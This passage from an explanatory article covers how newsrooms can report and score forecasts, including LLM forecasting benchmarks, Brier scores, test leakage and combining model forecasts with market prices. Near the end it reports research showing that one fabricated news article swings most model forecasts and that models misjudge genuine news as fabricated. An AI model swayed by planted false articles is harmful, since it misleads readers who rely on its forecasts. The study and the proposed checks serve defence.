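|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 60.7% | 56.7% | 17.8% | 32.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 38.0% | 57.8% | 7.7% | 19.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 28.0% | 26.0% | 5.8% | 7.9% |

Writing code nearly doubled o4-mini's marks on the hardest questions and more than doubled GPT-4.1's. Llama gained little, and models that often wrote faulty code could do worse with it. Every model scored lower without the guidance, whether or not it wrote code. The models could carry out much of an analysis that someone else had planned, but often failed to plan one themselves. All three models are from 2024 or 2025, and current models may need much less guidance.

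This is a failure of ability, and it needs a different remedy from the sensor explanations. More guidance would not have helped a model explain why a student slept badly, because the answer wasn't in the data, while a model that could not adjust for age needed more than Okumura's reminder. An editor can tell which problem a system has by asking it directly whether the record shows the cause and what other causes would fit. If it answers well but still writes an unsupported cause in the article, the fault lies in the prompt, the form or the final check.

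Wu and colleagues propose an approach that suits both problems. They use the language model only to guide the search for causal links, and use a statistical method to determine from the data which links to accept. In their experiments, this found causal structures more accurately than statistical methods alone or earlier methods in which the model's output affected which links were accepted.

A newsroom could do something similar with Harlow. The model would list possible reasons for the fall and the evidence that would tell them apart, such as the time of the recall notice. A reporter would then look for that evidence, or for an analyst willing to give a view. The list should stay out of the article, because readers could easily mistake the guesses for findings.

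## Forecasts in grounded reports

"Growth will slow" differs from the other sentences about Harlow because no source can show on the day of publication whether it is true. An editor who wants to know why the shares fell may still find an analyst or a time stamp that helps, but no record or source can supply next quarter's revenue yet.

A report can still be grounded if its sentences describe the forecast instead of the outcome. Harlow's expectations, the price on a prediction market and the result of a calculation are all facts on the day of the report, so a record can include them. A forecast is therefore supported if the named source made it, in those terms and on the stated basis.

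"Growth will slow" is also too vague to score later. Wang, Wang and Deng (2026), in *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows*, define a forecasting question as a yes-or-no statement with a rule that names the source for the outcome. One of their questions, posed on 1 July 2026, was whether the first estimate of British economic growth for the second quarter would exceed the 0.6% first published for the first quarter. The source was the Office for National Statistics' release of 13 August. For Harlow, the question could be whether it will report year-on-year revenue growth below 8.4% for the fourth quarter, with its results statement of 6 February as the source.

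### Copied, computed or made by a language model

A report can copy a forecast from a source, compute one with a statistical model or ask a language model for one. Harlow's newspaper could print any of these:

| Kind | Sentence | What an editor can check on the day |
|---|---|---|
| Copied from the company | Harlow expects revenue growth of about 5% in the fourth quarter. | The wording of Harlow's statement |
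| Copied from a prediction market | At noon on 24 October, market prices implied a 66% chance that Harlow's growth would slow. | The price at noon and the terms of the contract |
| Computed | Harlow's growth slowed after 14 of the 20 quarters in which it was above 8%, which suggests a 70% chance of a slowdown. | The past figures and the calculation |
| Made by a language model | An AI model put the chance of a slowdown at 80%. | That the model gave this figure, and that its sources contain the facts it used |

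A report can copy a forecast accurately from its source, but the forecast itself may still be poor. For example, a company may set its own forecast low so that it can beat it later. Crowds and markets have a better record. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about one million questions and contracts on four platforms. The forecasts generally matched how often events happened, but those on some highly consequential subjects were systematically biased.

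A poll average needs particular care because it measures current opinion. A candidate with 52% of the vote in the average may have a chance of winning well above 52%, and calculating that chance requires a statistical model.

Anyone with Harlow's past figures can repeat the computed forecast and get 70%. The report can state the choices behind that number, such as looking only at quarters with growth above 8%, and the assumption that the future will resemble the past.

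Nobody can reproduce a language model's 80% forecast in the same way, because the model might give 75% the next time, and its written reasons may not be what produced the number. But an editor can check whether the model's forecasts contradict each other. Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) point out in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* that a candidate can't be more likely to win by at least 5% of the vote than by at least 1%, yet systems that answer such questions separately often break this rule. Similarly, a model contradicts itself if it gives Harlow's growth a 60% chance of being below 8% and a 65% chance of being below 6%.

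Software can detect such conflicts on the day, but removing them well takes more work. Yuan and colleagues trained a small model to reconcile related forecasts from OpenAI's GPT-5.1 by reading the reasoning behind each one. This reduced three measures of contradiction by 82% to 90% and the forecasts' Brier score, a measure of error explained below, by 9.3%. Simply adjusting the numbers until they agreed removed every contradiction but reduced the error by only 2.8%.

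### Calibration and the Brier score

A forecaster is calibrated if events happen as often as its probabilities imply. For example, about 70% of the events it gives a 70% chance should happen. A single event can't show whether a forecaster is calibrated.

The Brier score measures the error of a set of forecasts. If *p* is the probability given to an event, and *y* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, then for *n* forecasts

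Brier score = [(*p*₁ − *y*₁)² + … + (*p*ₙ − *y*ₙ)²] ÷ *n*.

Lower scores are better. A forecast of 0.8 scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it doesn't. Someone who always answers 0.5 scores 0.25 whatever happens.

Forecasters do best on this score by giving the probability they really believe. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026), in *Foresight Arena*, give the standard proof. If the true chance of an event is *q*, a forecast of *p* scores on average

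(*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*).

Only the first part depends on the forecast, and it is zero when *p* equals *q*. If the true chance is 80%, a forecast of 80% scores 0.16 on average, a forecast of 100% scores 0.20, and a forecast of 50% scores 0.25.

Calibration alone doesn't make a forecaster useful. Suppose growth slows at five of ten companies. One forecaster gives all ten a 50% chance and scores 0.25. Another gives five of them an 80% chance, and four of those slow. It gives the other five a 20% chance, and one of those slows. It scores 0.16. Both forecasters are perfectly calibrated, but only the second told readers anything about particular companies. Statisticians call this ability resolution, and the Brier score combines it with calibration:

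Brier score = uncertainty + calibration error − resolution.

Uncertainty depends only on how often the events happened and is 0.25 here. The second forecaster has no calibration error and a resolution of (0.8 − 0.5)² = 0.09, so its score is 0.25 − 0.09 = 0.16.

Scores can be compared fairly only when forecasters answer the same questions, because uncertainty varies between sets of questions. If only one in ten events happens, a forecaster who always answers 10% scores 0.09 without knowing anything about any particular event.

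Showing that a forecaster beats the market also takes many questions. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov calculate that it takes about 350 resolved forecasts to have an 80% chance of detecting a forecaster whose true Brier score is 0.02 better than the market's. Detecting an advantage of 0.01 takes about four times as many. A newspaper that made one forecast per quarter for Harlow alone would need about 87 years to collect 350, so it has to combine results from many companies.

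### Missed forecasts and invented ones

If the newspaper prints the computed forecast of 70% and Harlow's growth then rises to 9%, the forecast gets a poor score of 0.49, but the sentence is still faithful to its source. A calibrated forecaster should miss three in ten of its 70% forecasts, and if all of them came true, its probabilities would be too low.

An invented basis for a forecast is a hallucination. If nobody ran a statistical model, the sentence "A statistical model gives a 70% chance of a slowdown" is unsupported, even if growth does slow. So is "Analysts expect a slowdown" if the record contains no such analysts, and so is a forecast based on a supermarket contract that appears in none of the sources. An editor can catch all of these on the day, as they would any other unsupported fact.

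### Models against expert forecasters

Until recently, the best human forecasters were clearly ahead of AI models. In October 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported a Brier score, where lower is better, of 0.101 for the best model, GPT-4.5, and 0.081 for superforecasters (people with outstanding records in forecasting competitions). Both scores come from ForecastBench, the institute's ongoing test of AI systems on events that have not yet happened.

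According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters in accuracy by July 2026, including ones from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind. Cassi AI's system, which led, breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and combines forecasts from several models.

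ForecastBench has two types of question. Software generates dataset questions from sources such as economic statistics and share prices. These questions suit AI because they involve looking up a lot of data and working out how often things usually happen. The other questions come from prediction markets and forecasting sites, and often concern one-off events. Cassi's system was the first named system to rank above the superforecasters' median on these too.

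The human results in this comparison are out of date. The superforecasters last took part in 2024, so the institute estimates how they would have done on later questions, and those estimates become less reliable with time. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that a fixed result from 2024 is no substitute for people forecasting the same questions now. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the answer, but the institute has acknowledged the same weakness and planned a new human round for autumn 2026.

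High scores on the market questions may also come partly from copying the market's current price, which ForecastBench gives each forecaster. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) looked at the 527 forecasters tested by 11 August, some of which had too few resolved questions to assess. On market questions, 442 did worse than the price they were given, and none reliably beat it. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest. If a market on Harlow's growth existed and had enough traders, the newspaper might do best to copy its price.

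The forecasting site Metaculus offers a more recent comparison between bots and people. Each season, ten professional forecasters answer some of the same questions as the competing bots, which can't see the professionals' answers. Metaculus then compares the professionals' combined forecasts with those of the ten best bots. A score of 0 means the two teams did equally well, and a negative score means the professionals won.

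The bots scored −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025, −1.25 in spring 2026 and −0.26 in summer 2026. The last two gaps are small enough to be chance, as Wilson (2026) reports for the summer in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*. The professionals still did better individually, and four of the ten beat every bot in the summer, down from nine in the spring.

The bots' results vary widely. A team of all 274 summer bots scored −12.08, so a newspaper can't assume that an AI forecaster will do as well as the best ones. In the spring, the top bots beat the professionals at forecasting numbers, such as how many cars Tesla would deliver, but lost on yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions. That season had only 99 shared questions, too few to be sure about differences between question types.

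Bots have also done well in an open competition on the same site. de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, reports that in late August they held five of the top ten places in the summer Metaculus Cup, including first. He works with one of the companies involved, but a year earlier he had written that the best models couldn't compete with the best people.

The top results come from specialised systems. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, estimates that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude are about six months behind. He also says that researchers don't yet know how well the results carry over to other kinds of question. One is the conditional forecast, such as how likely Harlow's growth is to slow if it has to recall a second soup. These forecasts are hard to score, because if there is no second recall, nobody learns whether the forecast was good.

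### Tests on past events

Researchers can get results much faster by asking models about events that have already happened. Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, gave six models 3,000 resolved questions from the prediction market Polymarket, without market prices, news or search. On questions resolved from 30 June 2025 onwards, four Claude models scored between 0.183 and 0.192. Always forecasting the base rate, the overall share of events that happened, scored about 0.216. One Qwen model did no better than the base rate, and a smaller one did worse.

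The newer Claude models were no more accurate than the older ones. Stronger models have come out since, and Li and colleagues did not compare the six models' forecasts with market prices. Their result is still a reason not to ask a model for Harlow's prospects without giving it any information, because the answer may be only slightly better than the base rate.

Tests on past events can suffer from leakage, in which a model has access to the outcome it is supposed to forecast. *HINDCAST* (Ye, Dineen and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways this happens. The outcome may be in the model's training data, so a model asked today who will win the 2022 football World Cup can answer Argentina because it was trained on text that reports the result. Or a search may return an article from after the event. In both cases, the test measures recall or reading rather than the ability to forecast.

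Li and colleagues chose 30 June 2025 to prevent models from having seen the outcomes in training, but that date isn't late enough. They list training data running to July 2025, August 2025 and January 2026 for three of the four Claude models, so those models could have seen some of the outcomes. The effect was probably small, because the fourth model, Claude Opus 4.1, had data only to March 2025 and got the best score.

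Live tests such as ForecastBench and the Metaculus tournaments avoid leakage because nobody knows the outcomes yet. But researchers may have to wait months for results, and forecasters tested at different times answer different questions.

In a replayed test, a model makes forecasts from a past date using only what was public by then. Ye and colleagues used a fixed archive of posts from the discussion site Reddit and restricted each search to posts from before the forecast date. Wang and colleagues posed 287 questions as of 1 July 2026 and let models search about 20 million archived news pages, plus live web pages screened by another model. The screening model judged only whether a page's text was public before July, without seeing the question or its answer, and withheld 16% of pages.

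The screening seems to have worked well. When Wang and colleagues had 3,087 pages reviewed again more thoroughly, only 14 of those that had passed contained later information. The archive holds nothing from after the forecast date, and searching it alone gave models about four-fifths of the improvement they got from searching both sources, so most of the improvement can't come from leaked outcomes.

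A test question can also reveal its own answer. Wang and colleagues cite a set of questions generated from news articles, where more than 40% of the questions originally contained the answer. A newspaper testing a system on old company results would have to check its questions as well as the system's sources.

### When news helps a forecast

News improved the average accuracy of all eight models that Wang and colleagues tested. The table shows five of them, with the paper's index converted back into Brier scores.

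| Model | No search | News archive only | Archive and web |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.209 | 0.180 | 0.173 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.214 | 0.183 | 0.176 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.202 | 0.189 | 0.181 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.236 | 0.190 | 0.183 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 0.247 | 0.245 | 0.233 |

The models that read the most pages generally improved the most with search. Claude Opus 5.5 was the most accurate without search, but it read less than one page per question and gained relatively little. Without search, every model did worse than the market price on 54 questions that matched Polymarket contracts. With search, six were close and the best three scored slightly better, though 54 questions are too few to show that they can beat the market.

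Accurate models weren't always well calibrated. With search, the average gap between stated probabilities and actual frequencies was about 6 percentage points for GPT-6 Astra and 11 for Claude Opus 5.5. Readers could therefore take Astra's probabilities more literally, even though the two models' Brier scores were similar.

The averages hide many failures. Wang and colleagues compared the models' average score on each question with the 0.25 of someone who always answers 50%. Search moved 41 questions from worse than 0.25 to better, but it moved 11 the other way, seven of them about finance. Another 76 stayed worse than 0.25 with or without search. In the cases Wang and colleagues examined closely, the models made three kinds of mistake:

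- They trusted a specific rumour over a newer official statement. In one case, the rumour was a launch date circulating on social media.
- They followed a consensus that was wrong. Box-office forecasts all overestimated a film's opening, and searching only returned more of them.
- They applied a fact to the wrong case, such as using one coin's production schedule to forecast another's.

For Harlow, the first mistake might mean believing a post about falling soup orders over that morning's results statement.

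News helps most when it already contains the deciding evidence, such as a central bank's split vote before its next decision. It helped little or did harm on geopolitical questions, perhaps because much of the coverage was commentary and competing predictions. The largest losses in any subject were on these questions, for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B with the archive alone and for Kimi K3 with both sources.

Ye and colleagues found the same pattern with nine small open models and 216 Polymarket questions. Reading Reddit posts improved the Brier scores of eight models, at best from 0.234 to 0.179. But the posts helped only where people had discussed the event in advance, and made forecasts worse where there was only speculation. The test probably overstates the benefit, because they chose questions for which the archive strongly supported the side that turned out to be right.

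Other added material can also fail to improve forecasts. In the LUCID test, no model's causal graphs of market effects improved both measures of forecast accuracy.

A single false article can do much more damage than speculation. In *One Fabrication Is Enough*, Zhang and Stadie (2026) tested five leading models on questions about share prices. After a model read one invented news report, 74% to 82% of the forecasts that had disagreed with the report switched to agree with it. A genuine article had this effect only about a third as often.

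Average accuracy hardly changed because some false articles happened to point in the right direction, so a newspaper that monitored only its average Brier score would not notice the problem. The models also couldn't reliably distinguish invented reports from genuine news. When Zhang and Stadie asked whether a passage was fabricated, the models answered yes for the false reports but also for nearly half of the genuine news. The strongest combination of filters the researchers tested discarded 39% of the genuine news.

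A forecast can be faithful to its source articles and still be wrong if one of them is false, just as a report can faithfully repeat a mistyped figure from a shared record. Harlow's newspaper could check for this risk by repeating the forecast with each article removed in turn. If removing one unconfirmed report lowered the predicted chance of a slowdown from 80% to 45%, an editor would know to verify that report first.

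### Adding a model to an existing forecast

A newspaper often has a forecast from a market, a group of forecasters or a statistical model. In *When Do Language Models Add Value?*, Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji (2026) studied whether a language model can improve such a forecast. They tested four open models, without access to news, on 4,974 resolved questions. For statistical forecasts of American economic data, they used the figures available on the forecast date, because later revisions would have included information from after that date.

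The best language model on its own had a Brier score of 0.0946, about 25% worse than the existing forecasts' 0.0757. Combining the two lowered the score to 0.0732, about 3% better than the existing forecasts alone, which is possible when the less accurate forecaster makes different mistakes.

If *g* is the existing forecast and *f* the language model's, the combined forecast is

*h* = *g* + *λ*(*f* − *g*),

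where *λ* is the weight given to their disagreement. Tiwari and colleagues give the example of a market that puts the chance of an interest rate cut at 70% and a language model that puts it at 55%. With a weight of 0.2, the combined forecast is 67%.

They set the weights using earlier questions with known outcomes. The best weight is

*λ* = −(average of *d* × *e*) ÷ (average of *d*²),

where *d* = *f* − *g* is the disagreement and *e* = *g* − *y* is the existing forecast's error. The weight is positive if the language model tended to be lower when the existing forecast was too high, and higher when it was too low. If the disagreements had no relation to the errors, the weight is zero and the language model adds nothing.

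The benefit depended on the existing forecast. These are some of the Brier scores:

| Source of the existing forecast | Existing forecast | Combined forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Polymarket | 0.0601 | 0.0597 |
| INFER, a site for crowd forecasts | 0.0716 | 0.0668 |
| Statistical model, American economic data | 0.1678 | 0.1600 |
| Statistical model, Yahoo Finance data | 0.2418 | 0.2415 |

The gains on Polymarket and Yahoo Finance questions were too small to distinguish from zero. The Yahoo Finance scores were barely better than always answering 50%, so combining forecasts is unlikely to help a newspaper predict Harlow's share price. Across all 520 questions with a statistical forecast, the language models improved the score by about 2.7%.

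The language models helped most where few people had taken part. Their total weight averaged 0.20 in the quarter of markets and crowds with the least participation, and 0.03 in the quarter with the most. Busy markets may already reflect most of the information a language model has.

Tiwari and colleagues also found that showing the language model the existing forecast first cut the model's contribution by about half, presumably because its answer moved towards that forecast. Harlow's newspaper should therefore ask the model for a forecast before showing it the paper's own forecast of 70%. If the model answers 80% and its answer has a weight of 0.2, the combined forecast is 72%.

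In a further test on 1,173 later questions, the gain was similar but small enough to be due to chance. Current models with access to news could contribute more, since some matched market prices in Wang and colleagues' test.

### What a report can state

A report can support a forecast by giving its source, its probability, the date when the outcome will be known and the forecaster's past record. For the computed forecast about Harlow, the record might contain these fields:

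| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Source | The newspaper's statistical model |
| Question | Will Harlow report year-on-year revenue growth below 8.4% for the fourth quarter? |
| Probability | 70%, calculated on 24 October |
| Resolution | Harlow's results statement, due on 6 February |
| Past record | Brier score of 0.19 on 400 company forecasts, against 0.22 for the base rate |

A template could turn them into: "Our statistical model gives a 70% chance that Harlow will report slower growth on 6 February. It has made 400 such forecasts and has been more accurate than assuming the usual rate of slowdowns." An editor can check every part of this before publication.

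A company forecast such as "about 5%" comes without a probability, and the report shouldn't include an invented one. It can still give the forecaster's record, for example that Harlow met its own forecast in nine of the last twelve quarters. If a forecaster has no record, the newspaper can say so or leave out the forecast.

The record should cover similar questions, because success with election forecasts is weak evidence of skill at forecasts about food companies. It also has to include every forecast the newspaper published. On 6 February, software can add the outcome and update the score, whether the forecast did well or badly. For forecasts by a language model, the newspaper should name the model's version and keep a separate record for each version, since Li and colleagues found that a newer version isn't necessarily a better forecaster.
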